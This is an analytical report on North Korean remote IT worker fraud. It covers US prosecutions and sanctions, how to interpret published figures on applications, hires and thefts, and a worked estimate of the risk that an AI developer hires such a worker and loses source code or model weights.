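Most employers will never be highly confident that North Korea directed a worker, but they don't need to be to dismiss someone for using a false identity. They can record the case as "false identity established, North Korean direction possible but not established", with the date, their reasons and a list of the evidence they kept. If the same bank account or photograph later turns up at another company, someone can reopen the case.

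## What US prosecutions and sanctions have established

Court cases provide some of the best public evidence about these schemes, because prosecutors can obtain bank records, messages and laptops that an employer never sees. But prosecutors can convict an American of hosting laptops for a fraudulent worker without proving that North Korea directed the worker.

### How enforcement works

US police can arrest facilitators who live in the United States, but rarely the workers, who are mostly in China, Russia or North Korea. The Justice Department calls its campaign the "Domestic Enabler Initiative", referring to the facilitators in the United States. Prosecutors still charge people abroad, which publicises their names and methods and makes it risky for them to visit a country that might extradite them.

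The authorities also seize equipment and money. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that they had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, 21 websites and 29 financial accounts. Some of the websites had made shell companies look like real businesses. The accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, although the scheme that used them had brought in more than $5 million, so the facilitators had presumably sent most of the money on.

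The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose sanctions without a trial. Sanctions freeze anything the target owns in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with the target. They can also affect someone who owns nothing in the United States, such as a money changer in Vietnam, because a foreign bank that knowingly handles significant business for a person under these sanctions can lose its access to the US banking system.

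### Three cases

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity its user had assumed. She also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, and forged payroll cheques. The workers used 68 stolen identities and got jobs at 309 US companies, including a carmaker and an aerospace manufacturer. They also tried to get hired by two government agencies, generally without success.

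Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, and a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison that July. She claimed to have helped the North Koreans unwittingly, according to Fortune (2025). Her plea establishes that she took part in a fraud, but not, by itself, that she knew which country the workers served.

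Prosecutors were more explicit about Kejia Wang of New Jersey, alleging in a charging document that he knew the workers were acting for North Korea (Justice Department, 2025). According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet people involved in the scheme, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He then managed at least five American facilitators, including Zhenxing Wang, also of New Jersey. Together, the facilitators hosted hundreds of computers.

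The workers in this scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, including a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty, and in April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing to 92. The judge also ordered them to give up $600,000 they had earned from the scheme. Eight other defendants were still at large, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information.

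On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment in Ohio and raids in Texas. The indictment charges fourteen people: ten in China, two whose names remain secret, and two Americans, whom police arrested. Prosecutors allege that workers obtained jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. One of the Americans allegedly lent his name and a fake driving licence. The other hosted laptops and received about $190,000 from five employers, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026).

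In Texas, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in late September and seized about 187 devices. News reports often treat the Ohio and Texas operations as one and attribute the $3 million in the Ohio indictment to the Texas laptop farms. The Justice Department did not respond when asked whether the two operations were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), so the $3 million shouldn't be treated as the Texas farms' earnings.

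The number of devices is also a poor guide to the number of employers. North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) quotes an FBI official in Dallas as saying that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company". But the 187 devices include KVM devices as well as laptops, so counting one company per device could overstate the number of employers. In Chapman's case the same method would understate it, because agents found just over 90 laptops in a scheme that had reached 309 companies.

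| | Chapman | The Wangs | Ohio indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 309 | More than 100 | More than 70 |
| Revenue | $17.1 million | More than $5 million | About $3 million |
| Revenue per company | About $55,000 | About $50,000 | About $43,000 |
| Scheme began | 2020 | About 2021 | 2019 |
| Charges became public | May 2024 | June 2025 | October 2026 |
| Result | Guilty plea, 102 months | Guilty pleas, 108 and 92 months | Two arrests, allegations not yet tested |

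### What the revenue per company means

The three averages are fairly close, ranging from $43,000 to $55,000. A developer on $120,000 a year would earn that in about four to six months, which suggests that many of the jobs were short, part-time or badly paid.

The averages may hide large differences between companies. In a Florida case from January 2025, prosecutors counted at least 64 companies, but the $866,255 in revenue they reported came from only ten of them, according to Legal Newsline, an average of about $87,000 each. An average over all 64 would be less than $14,000, but that figure is meaningless because it treats the other 54 as having paid nothing. Officials gave no such breakdown when they announced the other three cases, so some of those companies may have paid very little and others may have paid several years' salary.

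Revenue per company also doesn't measure the harm to an employer. The employer received some work for the wages, but may have had to pay for lawyers and network repairs. In the Wang case, these costs and other damages came to at least $3 million, or roughly $30,000 per company. These figures can't be used to count the workers either, because one worker may hold several jobs and several people may share one.

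### From first placement to charge

Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025). Mallin's *3 North Koreans infiltrated US companies in 'staggering' alleged telework fraud* (2024) reports that prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 16 May 2024. The delay from the start of the scheme was about four years, as it was in the Wang case. It was about seven years in the Ohio case and nearly seven in the Florida case, where the Justice Department dates the scheme from April 2018.

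Most of this time passed while the schemes were still running. Prosecutors announced charges seven months after searching Chapman's home and eight months after the October 2024 searches in the Wang case. In Ohio, the charges came about fifteen months after the alleged scheme ended. Investigators may have been watching for some time before they acted, so the delay doesn't show when anyone first noticed the schemes.

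These delays are measured from the first activity in each scheme, and many of the companies hired their worker later. They also cover only schemes that led to charges. An employer may have ended another scheme within a week without telling the police, and a scheme that began in 2024 may still be running. But if the pattern holds, a scheme that places its first worker in late 2026 might not appear in a public indictment until 2030 or later.

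### Why the court record can look like ordinary fraud

An ordinary identity thief could have committed all three of Chapman's offences. Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty only to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. The Ohio charges are wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. These offences suit prosecutors because laptops and bank records can prove the lies, stolen names and payments involved. The Florida indictment is an exception, since the Justice Department also listed the main US sanctions statute.

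The defendants' nationalities may not reveal the connection to North Korea either. The Justice Department described the ten people it charged in the Wang case as American, Chinese or Taiwanese. The link appears in the description of the scheme. A researcher who counted state-directed cases by searching for espionage or sanctions charges would miss the Wang case, and one who sorted cases by offence would classify it as ordinary fraud. Employers make the same mistake, but the researcher would have the correct explanation in the case file.

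How far a case has progressed also matters. An **allegation** is what prosecutors say they can prove, and the law presumes the defendant innocent. The Ohio case still consists entirely of allegations. Prosecutors also name an Ohio resident as a co-conspirator and allege that he kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000, but they haven't charged him or explained why not.

A guilty plea is an admission that, once a court accepts it, produces a conviction just as a jury's guilty verdict would. Chapman and both Wangs were convicted this way, so no jury heard the evidence against them. Their pleas establish that they committed the offences, but don't prove every figure in a press release or the charges against the eight people still at large.

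### Sanctions on managers and money changers

OFAC announced sanctions related to the IT workers three times in July and August 2025. The targets included people from Russia, China, India and Burma, according to *From Deepfakes to Sanctions Violations* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell.

The targets of the March 2026 sanctions included Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages teams of IT workers abroad. The U.S. Department of the Treasury said the head of a Vietnamese company had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years, including earnings from workers linked to Amnokgang. It also named the leader of a team of freelancers in Boten, Laos, and two people who helped him with contracts and payments.

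On 28 October 2026 OFAC sanctioned ten people and the First Financial and Technical Development Center, a North Korean-controlled organisation in Russia. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports that Vitold Obertas, a Russian, allegedly handled nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency conversions and at least $1.25 million in other transactions for North Korean officials, and that another Russian, Ilya Boykov, allegedly converted $3.5 million. Australia and the European Union also imposed sanctions related to North Korea that month, The Korea Times reported.

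Six of the ten were IT workers, who together had earned the centre more than $750,000 since 2025. That would be about $5,700 per worker per month over 22 months, well below the usual quota of $10,000. The Treasury may have traced only part of their income, or the workers may have started later or been doing badly.

The US Treasury Department can sanction people without proving its case to a jury. It publishes a summary of its reasons, and people it sanctions can petition its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) to remove them from the sanctions list. The announcements are therefore good evidence of what the US government believes about these networks, but weaker evidence against a particular person than a guilty plea.

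### What the employer risks

An employer that pays a North Korean IT worker may break US sanctions law. OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, without showing that the employer knew or should have known whom it was paying. On criminal liability, Crowell advises that the Justice Department can become involved if there is evidence that the company knew it was dealing with a sanctioned person. If the worker saw controlled military or technical data, the company may also have broken export rules.

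In practice, the government has mostly treated deceived employers as victims. All the enforcement actions Crowell listed in September 2025 were against people and companies accused of running or helping the schemes. This is some reassurance for an employer that was fooled and stopped paying when it found out, but much less for one that had good reason to suspect a worker and kept the person on to finish a project.

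Paying a ransom adds to the risk. Companies usually pay salaries unaware of the fraud, but they pay a ransom knowing that the recipient is committing a crime. The Treasury's 2021 ransomware advisory, summarised by the law firm Covington (2021), strongly discourages ransom payments and warns that strict liability applies to them too. An employer that mistakes a North Korean worker for an angry former contractor and pays the ransom could therefore still face a penalty. It can ask OFAC for a licence to pay, but JD Supra notes that OFAC starts from a presumption of refusal.

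Reporting the demand quickly can reduce the penalty. Under the 2021 advisory, OFAC counts a prompt report to law enforcement and full cooperation in the company's favour. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also gives credit for good security beforehand, such as offline backups and an incident response plan. Backups won't stop a worker from publishing stolen code, but they may still help the company's case with OFAC, although none of these measures guarantees immunity.

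An employer that finds out after the worker has left can still voluntarily disclose the payments to OFAC, which Crowell says may help mitigate enforcement. The decision is harder when the evidence is weak, because the company would be reporting a possible violation it can't confirm. It can report the false identity to the FBI without claiming to know who was behind it, and the FBI may be able to match the bank account or delivery address to another case.

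### Has enforcement reduced the scheme?

Enforcement has ended some placements and put some important facilitators in prison, but nobody has shown that it has reduced the total number of workers or their income. The Treasury's estimate of nearly $800 million covers 2024, before most of the sentences and sanctions described here, and there is no comparable estimate for a later year.

The available evidence suggests growth, but it isn't strong. Crowell cites a 2025 CrowdStrike finding of a 220% increase over twelve months in the number of companies that North Korean workers had infiltrated. CrowdStrike was also getting better at finding these workers and had more reason to look, so increased detection may explain some of the rise.

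The seizures are small compared with the scheme. Even if all 187 devices seized in Texas were laptops used for different jobs, they would account for fewer than one job for every seven workers on MSMT's lowest count of 1,450, and many workers hold several jobs. A worker who loses a laptop can also apply elsewhere under another name. CrowdStrike, which helped with the Texas operation, expects raids on laptop farms to have only a "limited impact", mostly in the area where they happen.

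The evidence that the scheme has changed form is much better. The FBI attributes the workers' growing use of facilitators partly to law enforcement and partly to better detection by companies. Teams have also moved to smaller laptop farms, and Otto reports that since May 2026 they have disguised video capture cards as ordinary webcams. Some changes are more dangerous for employers. According to the FBI's October notice, as quoted by Greig, workers have hired Americans to go to victim companies and laptop hosts' homes to intimidate people.

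These changes probably make the scheme more expensive to run. In the Wang case, six American facilitators received about $696,000, or nearly 14% of the $5 million in revenue. A team that needs more homes, interview stand-ins and fingerprints will have more people to pay. If costs rise enough, some teams may earn too little to be worth keeping, but there are no published figures on how the facilitators' share has changed over time.

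Long prison sentences may also discourage potential facilitators who understand what they are being asked to do. But the workers recruit some people who don't, and a nine-year sentence is unlikely to deter someone who thinks they are being paid to look after a laptop for a Ukrainian refugee.

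## What the published figures count

Court cases become public years after a scheme begins, so the more recent figures mostly come from companies. Some of these figures count job applications, while others count hires or security incidents. News reports often treat them all as measures of how many North Koreans have been hired.

An employer needs to distinguish three rates. The **attempt rate** is the share of job applications that come from North Korean IT workers. The **placement rate** is the share of hires over a stated period who are North Korean IT workers. The **theft rate** is the share of those placements in which the worker deliberately takes data. Calculating any of these rates requires a count and a total to divide it by, but most published figures are counts without totals.

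### Applications

The largest count from a single employer is Amazon's. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* that the company's tally had roughly doubled in a year. According to HR Grapevine, the tally from April 2024 to December 2025 was more than 1,800, including attempts to get in through contractors. If both totals start from the same date, Amazon went from flagging about 90 attempts a month to about 175.

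That increase is large, but smaller than Amazon's earlier figures implied. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said North Korean applications had grown by an average of 27% a quarter during 2025. At that pace the total would probably have passed 5,000 by the end of 2026, so either the growth slowed or Amazon changed what it flags.

Amazon identifies suspects with an AI model that looks for links to nearly 200 "high-risk institutions", oddities across applications and inconsistent locations, and people then check the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*. Kell's *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (2025) adds that the signs include former employers that don't exist and a plus sign before the phone number. An honest applicant who grew up abroad may also use the plus sign, so some of the 3,900 could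 be genuine candidates.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025) describes the earlier figure as a count of operatives, Tom's Hardware as profiles, and Kell as attempts. These counts could differ widely, because one worker may run several personas and each persona may apply many times. In the cell that Nisos (2026) investigated, the average member sent about 7,600 applications in ten months, nearly twice Amazon's whole tally, though the cell's applications went to many employers.

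SentinelOne, a security software company, reported in 2025 that it had received about 1,000 job applications linked to North Korean operatives. It employs far fewer people than Amazon, so North Koreans may have made up a larger share of its applicants, or its analysts, who study such groups, may have recognised more of them.

Endorsed, a start-up that screens job applications, publishes a percentage instead. Gerut reports that the share of applications for remote US IT jobs with patterns Endorsed associates with North Korean schemes rose from 11% in the third quarter of 2024 to 44% a year later, and then to 47% in the latest quarter. These are percentages of the applications Endorsed analysed, and companies that pay for fraud screening may attract more fraud than most. They don't show how many of the flagged applications North Koreans actually sent. In the latest quarter, North Koreans would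 have sent about 5% of all the applications analysed if they sent one in ten of those flagged, and about 42% if they sent nine in ten. Some of the increase may also come from honest applicants starting to use AI to write and send applications.

A high attempt rate is possible even without a large number of workers. If all 1,450 workers in MSMT's lowest count applied as often as the Nisos cell did, they would send about 11 million applications in ten months.

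### Why an attempt count is not an intrusion rate

Nisos's figures are unusually useful because they cover several stages of one team's job search. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the team's 166,893 applications led to 21,645 interviews and at least 76 job offers, or about one offer per 2,200 applications. Some of the offers may not have led to jobs.

Technology companies were 42.6% of the organisations that made offers, but the cell applied mainly to technology companies, so this doesn't show that they were easier to fool. Comparing industries would require the number of applications sent to each.

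At the cell's success rate, 3,900 applications would produce about two offers. But this calculation can't show how many North Koreans Amazon has hired, because Amazon stopped the attempts it flagged, and any successful applicants would be among those it missed. ITPro reports one known case, a contractor who was detected through a typing delay. Dividing that one case by the 1,800 blocked attempts wouldn't give a placement rate either, because that would require the number Amazon hired, and Amazon can count only those it has found.

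A high attempt count can be a sign that an employer is good at detecting these applications. Suppose that two employers each receive 1,000 applications from North Korean workers in a year, and each hires 200 remote staff. The first flags 950 of the applications and hires one of the North Koreans it missed. The second flags 50 and hires five. If both published their attempt counts, the first would seem to have a problem nineteen times as large. But its placement rate is 0.5% (one of 200 hires), compared with 2.5% (five of 200) for the second.

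### Hires

Mandiant made the broadest claim about hires, saying in 2025 that nearly every Fortune 500 security chief it had spoken to about the problem admitted hiring at least one North Korean IT worker. This comes closer to measuring what employers fear, but the sample may not be typical, because a security chief who has had such a case is more likely to discuss the subject with a security company. The claim also depends on each company's own conclusion that its worker was North Korean.

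"At least one" also covers a company that hired a single contractor years ago and a company that hired thirty last year. Without a period, nobody can convert the claim into an annual rate. Suppose that "nearly every" means 95%, and that the chance of hiring at least one North Korean worker was the same every year:

| Years it took for 95% of companies to hire at least one | Chance for one company in one year |
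|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

Even the middle figure, a 45% annual chance, is compatible with a very low placement rate at a large company. If the company hired 1,000 remote workers a year, about one hire in 1,700 would be North Korean. The figure therefore doesn't imply a similar annual chance for a start-up that makes ten such hires a year.

TechRadar's *Amazon is reportedly being deluged with North Korean job applicants* cites a Microsoft figure of 300 US companies that hired North Korean workers between 2020 and 2022. Christina Chapman's scheme alone reached 309 companies between 2020 and 2023, so the two figures may largely cover the same employers and shouldn't be added together.

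Companies don't have to disclose that they hired a North Korean worker, which makes victims hard to count. Hylender, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, estimated the number of workers instead. They put the number of possibly stolen identities at 15,000 and assumed that a typical worker uses three to five at a time. That gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers, which they describe as "low thousands" with considerable uncertainty.

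This method could easily overestimate the number of workers. Workers discard identities, so someone who uses four at a time may have gone through ten or more. At ten identities each, 15,000 identities would mean 1,500 workers. MSMT's estimate of 1,450 to 3,200 workers is similar, but the two estimates may not be independent because DTEX contributed research to both.

### Attacks on technology companies

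Security companies may count a fraudulent hire as an attack or an intrusion. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) discusses a North Korean group that places IT workers in Western companies, which CrowdStrike calls Famous Chollima. "Almost half" is a share of attacks, not of companies. If a security company recorded 200 attacks and attributed 95 to North Korea, the share would be the same whether it protected 500 technology companies or 50,000. The share would rise if other countries' hackers became less active.

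CrowdStrike's data for April 2025 to March 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), show that technology, consulting and manufacturing each ranked above finance in how often attackers targeted them in the first quarter of 2026. Hands-on break-ins at financial institutions, in which a person operates inside the network, had grown 43% worldwide in two years. That figure covers every kind of attacker, so it doesn't measure growth in fraudulent hires.

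### Theft and extortion

No published count gives even an approximate theft rate. Hylender and colleagues found that the "vast majority" of the activity they reviewed was aimed at collecting pay. They also looked at claims that the workers help state hacking groups gain access, but did not have enough data to substantiate them. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers has described seeing workers hand over access to such groups. Both accounts can be right if these handovers are rare, or if CrowdStrike has evidence that it didn't share.

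Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which covers the company's investigations in 2025, reports data theft in 40% of cases and extortion over stolen data, without ransomware, in 10%. Those percentages cover intrusions by criminal gangs and spies of every nationality, so an employer can't apply them to North Korean IT workers.

The table lists the main figures by stage, with the information that would be needed to turn each into a rate.

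| Stage | Figure | Who counted, and for what period | How they identified North Koreans | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Nearly 3,900 attempts | Amazon, apparently April 2024 to December 2026 | AI model, then human checks | All applications for the same jobs |
| Application | About 1,000 | SentinelOne, reported in 2025 | Links to North Korean operatives | All applications to SentinelOne |
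| Application | 47% of remote IT applications | Endorsed, latest quarter as of September 2026 | Patterns associated with the schemes | Share of flagged applicants who are North Korean |
| Interview and offer | 21,645 interviews, 76 offers | Nisos, December 2024 to September 2025 | Access to one team's internal records | Offers that became jobs, and the employers' total hires |
| Hire | Nearly every security chief | Mandiant, reported in 2025, no stated period | Employers' own conclusions | Number of people asked, the period and total hires |
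| Theft or extortion | No overall count | | | Both the cases and the placements |
| Prosecution | 309 companies in the Chapman case | Justice Department, 2020 to 2023 | Criminal investigation | All companies hiring remotely, and undetected schemes |

### Who benefits from the figures

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell screening, detection or investigations: Endorsed, Nisos, SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Mandiant and DTEX. Microsoft, Verizon and Amazon also sell security services alongside their main businesses, but Amazon counted applicants for its own jobs.

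Commercial interest probably affects which numbers get published. A screening company has much more reason to announce that flagged applications have quadrupled than to announce how many of the flagged applicants were innocent.

### How incident reports file the workers

The big annual reports on security incidents don't establish how common these cases are, partly because the two best-known ones classify the workers differently.

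Mandiant counts North Korean IT workers as insiders. Insiders were the means of entry in 6% of the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify how the intruders got in, up from 5% in 2024. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers, so the workers accounted for between 3% and 6% of those investigations. Other insiders had taken bribes from criminals in return for access.

Elsewhere in the same report, Mandiant lists North Korean "employment fraud" among the ways attackers make money, next to extortion and stolen card data. Mandiant also tracks the workers as a distinct threat group, UNC5267, according to SecurityWeek. The labels describe different things (how the attacker got in, why, and who it was), so they don't conflict. But adding Mandiant's insider cases to its financially motivated ones would count many of the workers twice.

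Mandiant counts the IT workers separately from espionage, but the two are easy to confuse in its statistics because the median time to detection was 122 days for both. The IT worker figure excludes workers who are still undetected, so the typical placement may well last longer. Mandiant says these long cases helped push its overall median from 11 days to 14. That median now partly reflects how long companies take to notice a false employee, though it is commonly read as the time they take to notice a hacker.

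Verizon's report covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 breaches. It discusses North Korean workers in a separate chapter, outside its standard incident categories, and doesn't give the number of breaches that involved them. Many cases may not qualify as breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with "confirmed disclosure" of data to an unauthorised party. Employers would find it very hard to confirm the workers' routine screen recordings, for example.

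A confirmed theft would naturally be classed as "privilege misuse", which covers people who abuse access they were given. Verizon recorded 766 such breaches. In 60% of them the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails files to a personal account to work from home. About 33%, or roughly 250, were financially motivated. Even if North Korean workers had committed all 250, the total would be small compared with the estimated several thousand workers, who often hold more than one job. Most placements are therefore probably missing from this category.

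The insider shares in the two reports also cover different kinds of insider, though the figures look similar, at 6% for Mandiant and just under 4% for Verizon's privilege misuse. Mandiant's insiders are mostly North Koreans using false names, while Verizon's are mostly real employees breaking rules about data.

Suppose a contractor copies source code, loses the job for poor performance and then demands a ransom. The table shows how the case might be classified, depending on how much the employer finds out. The entries are inferred from the reports' definitions, and analysts at either company might classify it differently.

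| What the employer establishes | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance only | No case | No case |
| A false identity, but no confirmed loss of data | Insider, employment fraud | Possibly neither an incident nor a breach |
| A contractor copied source code | Insider, data theft | Breach through privilege misuse by an internal actor |
| The contractor was North Korean and demanded a ransom | Insider, extortion, financial gain | Breach by an internal actor, a state-affiliated external actor, or both |

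The last row is especially hard to classify under Verizon's categories because the worker is on the payroll and also works for a foreign state. An analyst who records only an internal developer with a financial motive omits the connection to North Korea, while recording only a state-affiliated outsider omits that the company hired the person.

Even a well-documented case appears in these reports only if their sources learn of it. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, and Verizon's come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. If an employer dismisses the contractor, pays nothing and calls nobody, the case will not appear in either report, however much code the contractor took.

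## Estimating the hiring risk for an AI developer

An AI developer can estimate its risk from hiring North Korean IT workers using the number of applicants, the share who are North Korean IT workers, how often those workers get hired and what a new employee can access. It needs its own estimate because most published figures lack totals and miss unrecognised cases. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the result will be rough, but the exercise helps the developer see which guesses matter and which precautions would change the estimate.

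The developer mainly needs to protect its source code and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough computing power.

### What is known about AI companies

There are no public reports of a North Korean IT worker working at a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't have to disclose such a hire and may not recognise one.

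People using false identities have applied for jobs at Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a filing that Anthropic made before its stock market listing in November 2026. The company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, not just a possible risk of the kind companies routinely list in such filings. In the quoted sentence, it does not name a country or say whether any of these people got a job.

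The broadest evidence comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. They saw a marked increase since mid-2023 in interviews at organisations focused on AI, including both pure AI companies and businesses adding AI to existing products. They judged that the workers were probably applying opportunistically as AI jobs multiplied, rather than diverting effort from other industries. If so, a developer that doubles its remote hiring should expect roughly twice as many of these applications, even if North Korea has no particular interest in AI.

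In at least two known cases, the job involved AI. KnowBe4's fake engineer was joining its internal AI team, and TechRadar reported that the Nisos investigation began with an application for a remote AI architect job. Neither company builds frontier models.

The best-documented theft from a company working on AI happened at a Californian defence contractor, one of the employers in the Wang case. According to the Justice Department, someone abroad used the contractor's laptop between 19 January and 2 April 2024 to access technical files without authorisation, and stole data that included information marked as subject to US export controls on military technology. The department repeated this account when it announced the Wangs' sentences. The contractor makes AI-powered equipment, and neither announcement mentions model weights, so the case is only a partial guide to the risk at a frontier developer.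 It does show that a scheme that made its money from salaries also led to the theft of military data from one employer.

Frontier developers also have to worry about existing staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) describes the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. Some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter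 controls on what employees can access.

The companies have been hiring people to deal with this. Anthropic took on 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI took on 22, up from nine, according to figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs cited by Ma. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter. Turnstiles don't stop an employee who works remotely through a laptop in someone else's home, so vetting and access controls matter more for this threat.

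Outsiders have one rough measure of these defences, the five security levels for AI developers that the think tank RAND proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer at level three should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, while levels four and five are for operations by capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes that the report placed both companies below level three. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, puts them "at or just below" it. On the less favourable reading, two of the leading developers had still not reached the level RAND set for stopping insiders two years after RAND proposed it.

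An estimate of hiring risk should leave out two other kinds of case, because the North Koreans involved weren't applying to work for the AI developer. OpenAI has found probable North Korean IT workers among ChatGPT's users. And according to a CNN report in the AI Incident Database, North Korean hackers built a fake recruitment site that advertised an invented product manager job connected with Anthropic's Claude. They wanted job seekers to run malicious code as part of a supposed coding test.

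### From applications to placements

The first step is to estimate the number of North Korean workers the developer hires in an average year:

*Placements a year = applications × share from North Korean workers × chance that such an application leads to a hire*

Suppose an AI developer receives 20,000 applications a year for jobs that could be done remotely. This total excludes jobs that require daily attendance, since a worker in Dandong could not fill them. If 1% of the applications come from North Korean workers, and one in 500 of those leads to a hire, the developer hires 20,000 × 1% × 1/500 = 0.4 North Korean workers a year, or two every five years. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.

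The chance of a hire has more evidence behind it than any other input, but that evidence is still very uncertain. The team that Nisos investigated received about one offer for every 2,200 applications. At that rate, the developer would make 0.09 such hires a year, or one every eleven years.

Data from Material Security, a company that monitors its clients' accounts and files, give a higher rate. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Material followed 2,429 suspected North Korean personas over a year. Of these, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, or about one in 90 of all the personas, reached onboarding. At that rate there would be 2.2 placements a year at the developer, 24 times as many as at the Nisos rate.

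Material counted personas, whereas Nisos counted applications. Of Material's personas, 41% turned up at more than one organisation (one turned up at 19), so many had several chances to reach onboarding. Material also counted a persona as onboarding once it had an offer letter or a background check under way, so some of the 27 may never have started work. The chance per application was therefore probably well below one in 90. The team Nisos studied sent out applications in bulk, and a team that chose its targets more carefully might succeed more often. One in 500 is a guess between the two rates.

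A frontier developer may not resemble the employers in either sample. It probably interviews more thoroughly than most. Conant and Tilley estimate that at most 10% of the candidates they tracked got past a first interview, though they are less confident in this figure than in their others. They also warn that companies can screen less rigorously when they rush to build engineering teams, as AI companies have been doing.

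Nobody has published the share of an AI developer's applications that come from North Korean workers. The percentages that screening companies flag can't substitute for it, because they include honest applicants. The developer could estimate the share by investigating a random sample of its own applications in depth. If the true share were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten applications from North Korean workers, which is enough to distinguish 1% from 5% but not from 0.7%.

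### From placements to stolen code or weights

A placement leads to theft only if the worker can reach something valuable and then takes it:

*Thefts a year = placements a year × chance of access × chance of taking the asset*

*Chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − e^(−thefts a year)*

The second formula converts the average number of thefts per year into the probability of at least one. If thefts happen independently, the chance of a year with none is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the average, and the chance of at least one is 1 minus that. For small averages, the chance of at least one theft is almost the same as the average.

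Suppose that 60% of the placed workers can access important source code during the job, and that half of those deliberately copy it. The average is then 0.4 × 60% × 50% = 0.12 thefts a year, which gives about an 11% chance of at least one theft in a year. Far fewer people need access to the weights, and moving such large files is conspicuous. If 5% of the workers can access the weights and 2% of those take them, the average is 0.0004 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one is about 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

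"Taking" here means copying a repository or a large part of one. The FBI's remark that workers almost always remove data refers to their screen recordings, which might capture a few pages of code on an ordinary day. If those fragments counted as taking, nearly every worker with access would be included, and the 11% estimate would rise to about 21%.

The table varies the example one or two inputs at a time.

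| Change to the example | Placements a year | Chance of code theft in a year | Chance of weights theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 11% | 0.04% |
| One application in 2,200 leads to a hire, as at Nisos | 0.09 | 2.7% | 0.009% |
| One in 90 does, as in Material's count of personas | 2.2 | 49% | 0.2% |
| 5% of applications are North Korean | 2 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 20% of placed workers can reach the weights, and 20% of those take them | 0.4 | 11% | 1.6% |

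Uncertainty about the chance of a hire is enough to move the code estimate from "unlikely this decade" to "about even odds this year". The weights estimate stays low in every row, but it depends heavily on who has access. In the last row, raising the chance of access from 5% to 20% and the chance of taking the weights from 2% to 20% makes the theft about forty times as likely.

How much protection an asset deserves depends on the harm its theft would do as well as the probability of theft. In the original example, the developer should expect 300 times as many thefts of code as of weights, so the weights would account for most of the expected loss only if losing them did more than 300 times as much harm as losing the code. A developer might believe that about its most capable unreleased model, but is unlikely to believe it about a model it will soon retire.

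The yearly figures also add up. Over five years, the 11% chance of losing source code becomes 45%.

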